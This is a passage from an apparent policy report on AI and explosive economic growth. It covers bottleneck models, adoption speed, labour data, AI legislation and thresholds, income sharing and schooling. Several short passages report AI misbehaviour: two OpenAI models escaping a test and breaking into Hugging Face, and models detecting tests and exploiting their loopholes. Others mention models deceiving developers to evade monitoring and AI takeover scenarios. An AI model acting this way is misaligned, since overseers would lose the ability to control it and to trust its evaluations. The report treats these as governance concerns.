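The strongest economic argument against explosive growth is that bottlenecks would limit it. The failure of a cheap rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, and the economist Michael Kremer drew from it the idea that a process is only as good as its worst part. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such parts "weak links". In their model every task is essential, so even if some tasks could be done in unlimited amounts, the others would still limit total output.

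The key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero it cannot do so at all, and at one or above no task is indispensable. If machines did a share s of the economy's work in unlimited amounts at no cost, output would rise by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

Software is about 2 per cent of the US economy, so with σ at one half, unlimited free software would raise output by only 2 per cent. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3. At that value, automating all cognitive work, about a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth.

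Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for the same situation gives far larger gains because it spreads the people and machines no longer needed for the automated work over the remaining tasks, which changes the exponent to 1 / (1 − σ). Jones and Tonetti hold the output of the other tasks fixed, as if those people and machines sat idle. The table applies both formulas.

| Share of the economy automated | σ = 0.3, freed workers idle | σ = 0.3, freed workers redeployed | σ = 0.5, freed workers idle | σ = 0.5, freed workers redeployed |
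|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent (software) | 1.01 times | 1.03 times | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| One third (all cognitive work) | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 95 per cent | 3.6 times | 72 times | 20 times | 400 times |

The two columns hardly differ for small amounts of automation. At 95 per cent automation, they differ by a factor of 20 for the same σ, and raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 multiplies the result in either column by about 5.5. Real economies would fall somewhere between the columns, because a displaced accountant would need time to become an electrician.

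Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may keep for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If some such tasks always need people, the world would become permanently much richer, but growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people improve at those tasks. They assume that rate is half a per cent a year, a quarter of today's growth rate.

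They also simulated the transition, letting automation produce ideas that lead to more automation. In the cautious version, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, as in US business since 1950, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent above its old trend. In the fast version, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people do. Growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and income in the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

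The fast version already fits poorly, since it starts with the economy growing by 4.2 per cent a year, twice the actual rate. It is also sensitive to details. The March 2026 paper puts income in 2050 at 7.4 times what the old trend would give, while Jones (2026), in the May slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, puts it at 23.5 times.

Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. By those estimates, 87 per cent of US productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950. But if the true pace of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the explanation of past growth largely fails.

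Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to consider, and expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, say instead that the sides disagree because AI researchers expect machines that can do nearly everything people do, while most economists base their estimates on recent models. Both explanations fit the table, where σ and the share of automated work each change the answer greatly.

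### How long adoption takes

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even very capable AI will spread slowly. They separate three stages, according to Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews. Invention produces a new language model, innovation turns it into a useful product such as a legal research tool, and diffusion gets law firms to use that product widely. They think most generative AI has reached only the first stage. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan writes that the transformative effects will come "over decades."

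History supports them on timing. Jones estimates that electricity and computers each took about fifty years to change the economy, and self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after they completed a 2005 desert race organised by the US military.

Slow adoption doesn't settle how large the change will be. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens replies that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. Erdil and Besiroglu add an economic reason to expect a late surge. If tasks depend on one another, automating each one removes a bottleneck, and automating the last few removes the worst bottlenecks. Automating 1 per cent of tasks a year would then produce slow growth for decades and very fast growth at the end.

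They concede that a long enough delay would prevent explosive growth. A 10,000-fold rise in output spread evenly over eighty years is growth of about 12 per cent a year. They think the longest plausible delay is thirty to forty years. If they are right, and widespread automation began today, most of the effect would arrive around 2056.

### What work and productivity showed in 2026

AI's ability to do paid work improved quickly in 2026. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent, while two other leading models scored about 21 per cent. This does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's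 argument, which is about adoption, but it does mean that the technology's limits explain much less of the delay.

A buyer who used Fable 5.2 for these projects would still have to find and redo the 59 per cent that fell short. Epoch AI found the same problem when it tested six recent models on tasks from its staff's work, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent of the standard Epoch AI expects of employees and Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, but no model fully met the standard on any task. In research, the models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. Jones and Tonetti would predict something close to this, since a model can do four-fifths of a job and still leave the employer needing a person for the rest.

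Effects on employment are small so far. US unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, and payrolls fell by 6,000 that month, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about one worker in 800. The true number could be higher or lower, because companies can blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway and can also leave jobs unfilled without announcing it. Goldman also estimates that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than its earlier trend would suggest, though many of those jobs will end when construction does.

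Jones sees these small effects as normal for an economy with weak links. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet there are now more radiologists and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job. Jones expects wages to fall where AI can do the whole job, such as driving for Uber.

National productivity figures cannot yet show which side is right. Jones and Tonetti estimate that US business productivity grew 1.2 per cent a year from 1950 to 2023, a baseline that predates the latest models. They cite a forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade, and a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that puts the figure at 0.7. Either effect would be hard to detect within a few years, because growth varies by more than that from year to year. Growth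 of 30 per cent would be obvious, and nothing close to it has occurred.

Capital's share of income, one of the signs that Nordhaus looked for, has begun to rise. It was 35 per cent in 1950, 33 per cent in both 1975 and 2000, and 42 per cent in 2023. If it kept rising at the pace it has since 2000, it would reach 100 per cent around 2170. Another sign, the share of the economy's income that goes to computing, has stayed between roughly 3 and 4.5 per cent since 1985, according to Jones's slides, because prices fell about as fast as use grew.

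### Changes that people could not undo

The world could become richer while most people permanently lost influence. Most people live by selling their labour, and they have influence partly because others need it. When workers strike, the employer loses output. If machines could do every job for less, an employer would lose nothing from a strike, and a government would lose nothing if its soldiers refused an order.

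In one version of Jones and Tonetti's future, machines eventually do every task and capital's share of income rises to 100 per cent. In the other, a few essential tasks always need people, and capital's share eventually falls to zero because machine work becomes so plentiful that almost all income goes to the remaining human work. In the cautious simulation, growth follows practically the same path in both cases for about 75 years, so growth figures up to 2056 might not show which future was coming.

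Jones is fairly optimistic about full automation because it would create an enormous income to share, and rich countries already redistribute a great deal. That optimism depends on the owners of the machines, or the governments that tax them, choosing to share. O'Neill and colleagues doubt that they would under the present economic system, and quote Hinton's prediction that AI will make a few people much richer and most people poorer.

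Some changes would be irreversible no matter how the income was divided. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. AI systems with their own aims could take control, or a small group could seize power by controlling the most capable AI. Whoever was in charge could also build their own values into laws and machines so firmly that later generations could not change them. No statistical series tracks these risks, and a long period without such an event would be little evidence that the next year was safe.

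Jones argues that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring harm sooner, because an attacker needs to break only one link in the chain. Someone could use an AI that writes excellent software to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory, even if that AI had hardly affected economic growth.

Others think people adapt better than these arguments suggest. Narayanan's slides rate preparation for catastrophic risks as unfinished but on track. A later guide to AI as Normal Technology points out that forecasters have a poor record on social effects. Many feared AI would manipulate elections more than it has, but few foresaw how many people would take up AI companions or that flattering chatbots would feed some users' delusions. This record is a reason to doubt confident predictions of any particular harm, but an unforeseen harm could still be irreversible.

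### If hardware stopped improving now

Much of the change in output would come even if chips never improved again. Companies have only begun to reorganise their work around current models, and better algorithms would continue to get more out of the same chips. The gain would last as long as companies replaced worn-out chips, which they could do at today's prices. By Nordhaus's reasoning, ordinary computing would add 8 to 11 per cent, but that gain depends entirely on thirty more years of better hardware.

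Explosive growth may not require the trend in computing to continue for another thirty years. Erdil and Besiroglu's model of digital workers assumes that hardware prices never fall. If the lower estimate of the brain's computing power is right, chips are already cheap enough, but software, robots and a large enough supply of chips are still missing. If the higher estimate is right, prices would have to fall to about a quarter of their current level before a normal rate of investment was enough. At recent rates of improvement, that would take three and a half to five years, and silicon chips can still improve that much.

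Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation requires machines of every kind, including those that cook, build and nurse, to improve as quickly as computers for about forty years. In a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson, which Erdil and Besiroglu describe, widespread machine intelligence raises output growth from 4.3 per cent a year to roughly the rate at which computing improves, about 40 per cent. If computing stopped improving, that source of growth would stop too, although people would keep the wealth it had already produced.

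An irreversible loss of control could happen without decades of growth in computing. A coup or an engineered pandemic takes weeks or months, and whoever attempted one would use the AI available that year.

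## What would political institutions have to prepare?

Governments would have to make rules for computing while it kept changing, and most legislatures work slowly. The European Union's AI Act took more than five years to go from a first proposal to giving regulators the power to inspect and fine the makers of the largest AI models.

### Five years for one law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and national governments agreed their version on 6 December 2022, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence*. The EU published the final text in July 2024. In *AI Act implementation timeline* (2025), the European Parliamentary Research Service expected the act to take at least three years to come into full effect. The EU has since postponed some of the later dates (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The table shows how much more computing a dollar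 would buy at each step if price-performance grew by 49 per cent a year, the trend for AI chips from 2023 to 2025.

| Step | Date | Computing per dollar (April 2021 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the law | April 2021 | 1 |
| National governments agree their version | December 2022 | 1.9 |
| Final text appears | July 2024 | 3.6 |
| Duties begin for makers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | 5.5 |
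| Commission can inspect and fine those makers | August 2026 | 8.2 |
| Rules begin for stand-alone high-risk systems | December 2027 | 14 |
| Rules begin for high-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2028 | 18 |

At a mid-range 37 per cent a year, the gain by August 2026 would be fivefold instead of eightfold. Software improved much faster. If better algorithms cut the calculations needed for a given AI task to a third each year, the task needed about 1/330 as many by the time enforcement began.

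The kind of technology being regulated also changed. The 108-page proposal used the word "chatbot" once, according to Reuters' *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI* (2023). The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* lists provisions for general-purpose AI, which people can use for many different purposes, among the changes that national governments agreed on six days after ChatGPT's release. By April 2023, members of the European Parliament were also rushing to update the draft.

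David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma for governments in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government could change its course cheaply but does not know which harms to prevent. By the time the harms are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Bengio and colleagues see a similar "evidence dilemma" in AI, where acting early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for proof can leave people exposed to harm. Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct.

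Faster progress makes the dilemma worse because people don't make decisions any faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the last century's events happen ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who helped negotiate, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a different and much riskier course. Ordinary procedure also causes delays. The US medicines regulator has to announce an advisory meeting at least 15 days ahead, which may be why its key meeting on the first Covid vaccine came almost a month after the trial results.

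Legislators can write a bill quickly, but passing it can take longer. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes how two members of the US House turned part of a 269-page discussion draft into a formal bill, the FRONTIER Act, in seven weeks. They finished in July 2026, but the bill had still not become law by early December.

### Knowing what is happening

The United States once had an Office of Technology Assessment that explained new technology to lawmakers. Congress created it in 1972, and by 1995 its staff had written about 750 studies, on subjects from lie detectors to missile defence. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw the work. The studies set out options and their likely effects without recommending one, so neither party could easily dismiss them as partisan.

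Republicans cut off funding for the Office of Technology Assessment, about $20 million a year, after they won Congress in 1994. They argued that other agencies could do the work and that the studies arrived too late. The second argument would be stronger today, because a study could take eighteen months or more, and computing price-performance growing at 49 per cent a year would rise about 1.8-fold in that time. Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the office, so it could reopen the office by funding it again. A technology assessment team at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, has done some of the same work since 2019.

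Government testing institutes can examine AI models directly. The UK opened one in 2023, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. A bill described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides would have CAISI track how capable AI systems are of developing their successors. Congress would then have a public source of information on this question. It now has to ask the companies, which decide what outsiders may publish.

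Such institutes may give false reassurance. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews one plan for checks before release, concludes that CAISI would need enough people and tools to keep up with every major model for the checks to have real force.

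Reporting duties let governments learn about failures that testers miss. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the incident from a company blog post. Under the July text of *The FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, reportable incidents would include stolen model files, loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring.

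Some reporting duties already exist. California has required large developers to report critical incidents since January 2026, according to Tam's *United States*, a guide for businesses. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes another federal draft that would make companies disclose mass layoffs linked to AI, which would give economists better figures than companies' own announcements.

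A reporting law's definitions determine how much a regulator learns. Two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require incidents to be reported within 15 days, but only if they occur outside structured testing and involve systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

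### Rules that start at a threshold

A rule triggered by a measurement starts early if growth speeds up and imposes little burden if growth stalls, whereas a rule with a fixed date takes effect whether or not the technology has arrived. The EU's AI Act uses training compute as a trigger. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and its developer then has extra duties. Compute is a convenient trigger because developers have to plan large training runs. As the law firm Pinsent Masons notes, they should know before they finish that they will cross the threshold.

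Better algorithms make this threshold of 10^25 training operations less effective. Nvidia's H100 does about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, so about 3,900 of them could reach the threshold in a month. If the number of operations needed to train an equally capable model falls threefold a year, then five years later 16 of the same chips could train one in a month, using about 4 × 10^22 operations, far below the threshold.

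A threshold set in dollars loosens even faster than one set in operations, because chips also get cheaper. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million to train. At recent rates, the effective compute that $100 million buys grows about 4.5-fold a year. If that continued for five years, a developer could train a model with about 1,800 times as much effective compute without exceeding the threshold, compared with about 240 times under a threshold set in operations.

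Fixed thresholds can also cover too many models. A leading training run already uses about 30 times the EU's threshold, so models well behind the best ones will increasingly cross it. Regulators would then spend time on systems that pose little extra danger.

Lawmakers have tried to make computing thresholds adjustable. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, and lets it include a smaller model whose capabilities match those of larger ones. In the US Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act also uses 10^25 operations but would adjust the threshold every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The FRONTIER Act starts at 10^26 operations, as did a Utah bill that failed this year after the White House opposed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's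 *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Legal triggers based on what a model can do would follow the danger more closely, but the measurements are imprecise. METR's interval for the speed-up at Anthropic, for example, was 1.5-fold to 2.8-fold. If a law took effect when the pace of progress doubled, the company and the regulator could argue for months about whether it had.

### Powers to inspect, delay or block

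*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the escalating powers that the European Commission's AI Office gained in August 2026. The office can demand documents. If these are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself and ask for access to the source code. It can then order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. Fines reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, 3 per cent would be more than €9 billion.

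The European Commission prefers to start with technical talks and use these powers only if they fail. It also has few staff to use them. The evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), while Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. National authorities, which supervise most other AI systems, are also behind. Gao reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight countries had told the Commission their single contact point.

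Christoph's comparison with another EU law suggests what to expect. Rules for the largest online platforms took effect in August 2023. Within months the Commission opened a case against X, and it later pursued TikTok, Meta and others. It imposed no fines in the first year, but the platforms began to take the rules more seriously.

The United States relies on voluntary measures. Executive Order 14409 sets up a voluntary review of new models before release and rules out mandatory licensing. In September, President Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed an accord that relies largely on internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, summarises a letter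 in which senators called the pre-release review unpredictable and its standards opaque.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals for binding AI rules. None was law in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Condition for release | Limits on the pace of progress | Stage |
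|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | No | Introduced in July, revised plan in November |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval | No | Announced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards | Yes | Discussion draft |

The SAFE AI Act bears most directly on the growth of computing. It would let CAISI enforce limits on how fast companies' models grow in capability, or on the inputs used to develop them, which could include compute. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. One of its three sponsors is a Republican. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the act as a minimum that states could exceed.

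Hashim and colleagues think the bill's biggest problem is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. At recent rates, a leading company's effective compute grows about twentyfold in that time.

The speed of testing also depends on who does it. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones, because there are only about five leading laboratories to check. A legal power also needs an office to use it, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the July version of that bill for doing too little to set one up.

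*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027 with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Overriding a presidential veto takes about 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Any bill would therefore need either Trump's signature or dozens of Republican votes to override his veto.

### Sharing the income if wages shrink

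In one of Jones and Tonetti's futures, all income eventually goes to the owners of machines. Governments would lose revenue long before that, because most of them tax wages more heavily than profits. Suppose a country taxes wages at 30 per cent and income from capital at 15 per cent. With capital's share at 42 per cent, the US figure for 2023, it collects 23.7 per cent of all income. With capital's share at 80 per cent, it collects 18 per cent, while more people need help.

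O'Neill and colleagues argue that if AI displaces workers on a large scale, governments will need a wealth tax and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). Otherwise, they expect inequality to rise and too few people to be able to buy what the machines make. However, the number of rich countries with a wealth tax fell from twelve in 1990 to four in 2017, partly because the rich moved their money and because many assets are hard to value.

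A basic income becomes easier to afford as output rises. The United States produces roughly $90,000 per person a year, so paying everyone $12,000 would take about 13 per cent of output. If output per person doubled, the same payment would take about 7 per cent. If growth stalled, it would still take 13 per cent, and some people might work less while the economy still needed their labour.

Public ownership would give people an income that does not depend on taxing someone else's profits. Alaska has invested part of its oil revenue since the 1970s and pays every resident a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. A government could hold shares in AI companies in the same way, although a country with no large AI company would have to buy them abroad. O'Neill and colleagues want to go further and treat AI as a commons, a resource its users govern together.

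Rep. Pramila Jayapal's proposed framework would leave AI companies in private hands but require them to hold a federal charter, renewed every ten years, and to give board seats to a union representative and a public-interest advocate (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). The framework, which is not yet a bill, does not define "AI company". That gap could matter a great deal, since banks, carmakers and shops increasingly build their own AI systems.

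Voluntary promises to share profits have not always lasted. In 2019, OpenAI capped its early investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

### Decisions that are hard to reverse

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that governments should settle some questions before AI can outthink people, because they may not be able to settle them well afterward. An agreement to share power is easier to reach while nobody knows who would win the AI race, because a company or country that is clearly ahead has less reason to sign.

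They suggest spreading data centres and chip supply chain factories across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties, so that no single group can cut off the rest. They also want governments to remove rules that stop officials using advanced AI, since a ministry without it would struggle to supervise companies that use it. The newer questions they list include what rights digital beings should have, if any deserve them, and who may own resources in space.

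Countries settled part of space law early and left part of it open. In 1967, two years before people landed on the Moon, the Outer Space Treaty barred countries from claiming it. The treaty left unclear whether a company may own what it mines, and in 2015 the United States decided that its own companies may. If AI and robots made such mining cheap, countries would be arguing over valuable property instead of a hypothetical case.

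For some problems, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept the optimists' argument that governments should wait because AI advisers will soon understand these questions better than people do now. But advice that arrives after a coup, or after a monopoly has formed, comes too late to prevent it. MacAskill and Moorhouse also recommend building and testing AI tools for negotiation and decision-making now, so that officials already trust them when decisions become urgent.

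### Institutions for the long term

Finland's parliament set up a Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Once each parliamentary term, the government sends parliament a report on the country's long-term prospects, and the committee's 17 members prepare the reply. The committee seldom handles bills, which limits its power. The political scientists Vesa Koskimaa and Tapio Raunio studied it in 2020 and found that it encouraged longer-term thinking among politicians but had little direct influence on policy.

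Wales went further with a 2015 law that requires public bodies to consider future generations and creates a commissioner to press them to do so. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new motorway around Newport, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019. Ministers cited its cost as well as the environmental damage, so it is unclear whether her opposition affected the decision.

Bodies with stronger powers have not lasted. Israel's commissioner for future generations, appointed in 2001, could delay bills by asking for time to examine them, and parliament did not renew the post after 2006. Hungary's ombudsman for future generations, who could suspend some official decisions that threatened the environment, lost separate status in a 2012 reorganisation. These few cases suggest that politicians tolerate advice about the distant future more easily than delay. A committee that had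 to hold hearings whenever compute or capital's share of income crossed a set threshold might have more influence than one that reports every four years.

### Would early rules do more harm than good?

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, which promotes independent testing of AI, says in a statement published by Capitol Releases that technology moves faster than any law. He argues that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work", and prefers competing private verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. The EU's experience is consistent with his argument on one point, since it postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules before they began to apply.

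Yet the same case shows that lawmakers can correct a rule faster than they can write one. The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, and the new dates were in place within nine months, whereas the original law took more than three years to write. If legislatures leave thresholds and technical standards to a regulator that must review them every year, mistakes need not last long. But this would give the regulator a lot of power, and companies would have good reason to lobby it quietly.

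Other opponents fear that strict rules would let rivals get ahead. The Trump administration sees AI as vital to global competition. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants binding rules, rejects a pause because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes his alternative, which includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. As the head of a leading company, he would benefit from rules that his own staff already follow.

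The objection that rivals would gain ground is strongest against long, unilateral pauses. A 90-day wait shortens a country's lead by at most three months, and export controls on chips already slow its main competitor. Rules on sales also bind foreign companies. The AI Act, for example, covers any model on the European market, wherever its maker is based. International agreement would weaken the objection further. The Office of Rep. Whitesides cites a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development when necessary.

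### What would pay off if growth stalled?

Computing may slow down well before 2056, so it matters which preparations would be wasted if it did.

| Measure | Worth taking if growth stalls? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing institutes and incident reports | Yes | Models trained on today's chips have already broken into outside systems |
| A technology assessment office | Yes | It costs little and can study any technology |
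| Powers to inspect and withdraw models | Yes | Existing models can already cause harm |
| Safeguards against a seizure of power | Yes | An attempt would use whatever AI existed at the time |
| Government approval for every leading model | Partly | It would still catch dangerous models but would delay many that differ little from earlier ones |
| Limits on the pace of progress | No | There would be little progress left to slow |
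| A large basic income | No | The economy would lack the extra output to pay for it |
| New rules for property in space | No | Mining there would probably stay too expensive |

Legislatures could still pass some of the last four now, with a trigger that delays them until they are needed. For example, a law could start paying a dividend when capital's share of income reached 50 per cent. In the United States it would take effect around 2043 if the share kept rising at its pace since 2000, much earlier if machines replaced workers quickly, and never if the share stopped rising. But as the share approached 50 per cent, the owners of the machines would have more money to spend on getting the law repealed, and workers who were easier to replace would have less power to defend it.

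## What would schools, universities and retraining have to prepare?

A child who starts school at six in 2026 will be 36 in 2056, and a teacher who is 25 today will be 55. Thirty years is about one career, so many of the people who would work through thirty more years of fast growth in computing have already left school.

The table shows what share of the workforce would have learned under an ideal new curriculum if every school in a country switched to it this year. It counts everyone aged 18 to 67 as part of the workforce and assumes equal numbers at each age.

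| Year | All their schooling under the new curriculum | Part of it | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| 2046 | 18% | 22% | 60% |
| 2056 | 38% | 22% | 40% |

Real reforms take longer. If a country needed ten years to write the curriculum and train its teachers, the 2056 row of the table would show what the 2046 row shows now, and three workers in five would not have been taught the new curriculum. The tools would also change while pupils were still in school. If computing per dollar kept growing at 49 per cent a year, the recent trend for AI chips, a dollar would buy 120 times as much computing at the end of twelve years of school as at the start.

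### Two forecasts from the start of the century

Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, expected the next thirty years to bring more change than the previous thirty. In *Thirty Years Forward, Thirty Years Back*, Gingrich (2000) concluded that America's top challenge might be education reform rather than defence, because pupils' ability in maths and science was "diminishing every year". His claim about maths is easier to check than his forecast of change, which he gave no way to measure.

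| US maths test | Early score | Highest score | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth grade (age 9–10) | 226 (2000) | 242 (2013) | 237 (2024) |
| Eighth grade (age 13–14) | 273 (2000) | 285 (2013) | 274 (2024) |
| Twelfth grade (age 17–18) | 150 (2005) | 153 (2013) | 147 (2024) |
| PISA, age 15 | 483 (2003) | 487 (2009) | 463 (2025) |

The first three rows come from a federal test, the Nation's Report Card. PISA is an international test run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. Gingrich was wrong about the trend he described, since fourth-graders' scores had risen 13 points in the ten years before he wrote. Scores kept rising for another decade, then fell, and older pupils now score about the same as or lower than pupils their age did in the early 2000s. Chalkbeat's *U.S. students score above average in reading*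 (2026) notes that the United States has nevertheless caught up with the OECD average in maths, mainly because other countries' scores fell faster. The OECD warned that incomplete responses from American schools may have biased the 2025 results.

Researchers do not know why scores fell. Computing became much cheaper over the same quarter-century, but that alone did not make pupils better at maths.

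The second forecast, the National Research Council's *Preparing for the Revolution* (2002), came from a panel of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. The panel expected computing to keep up its pace "for the next several decades" and perhaps accelerate, and it warned that people and universities "cannot rapidly change their behaviors". It called for a continuing national discussion rather than specific policies, which it thought would soon be out of date.

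The panel's forecast of computing speed was about a thousand times too high. It extrapolated that a $1,000 notebook computer in 2020 would run at a million gigahertz, or a million billion steps a second, but a good laptop that year could do around a trillion arithmetic operations a second. The panel was right about network speeds of gigabits per second.

The panel expected the 55-minute university lecture and the common reading list to matter less, and professors to become more like coaches, but it did not expect the campus to disappear soon. More than half of American university students now take at least one course online, but lecturing is still common. Marilyne Stains and colleagues observed about 2,000 university science classes in North America for a 2018 study in *Science* and found that 55 per cent consisted mostly of lecturing.

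Schools have been slow to adopt new tools before. Gutenberg printed his Bible in the 1450s, but schools did not use books widely for teaching until the end of the eighteenth century, according to *Computers and Education in the 21st Century*, a 1986 talk by the Stanford philosopher Patrick Suppes. Suppes, who pioneered teaching by computer, tried to describe education in 2084. He thought a century might be enough to build computers that could hold a good tutoring conversation, and it took less than forty years. He also expected elementary schools to change less than any other part of education, which has been true so far.

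### The race between schooling and technology

The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz explain a century of American wages as a contest between two growth rates. In *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008), new technology raises employers' demand for educated workers, while schools and colleges raise the supply. The yearly change in the wage premium, the extra pay that graduates earn over people who stopped at high school, is

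(growth in relative demand − growth in relative supply) / σ,

where σ measures how easily employers can replace one group with the other. Goldin and Katz's preferred value is about 1.64.

| Period | Growth in relative supply of graduates | Growth in relative demand | Change in the wage premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1980 | 3.8% a year | 3.7% a year | About zero |
| 1980–2005 | 2.0% a year | 3.5% a year | +0.9% a year |

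Demand grew at much the same rate in both periods. The premium rose after 1980 mainly because the supply of graduates slowed, so on this account the country could have limited inequality by educating more people. One weakness of this explanation is that demand can't be observed directly, so Goldin and Katz infer it from wages and supply. Later economists found that after the early 1990s the premium rose much more slowly than it would have if demand had continued on its earlier trend, even though computers were still improving quickly.

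More schooling helps in this model only while technology makes graduates more useful. If machines took over enough skilled work to stop relative demand for graduates from growing, while their relative supply kept growing at 2 per cent a year, the premium would fall by 1.2 per cent a year. If graduates earn 1.7 times as much as high-school leavers today, they would earn about 1.2 times as much in 2056. People might still want a degree for other reasons, but it would no longer reliably raise their pay.

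### Does AI help people learn?

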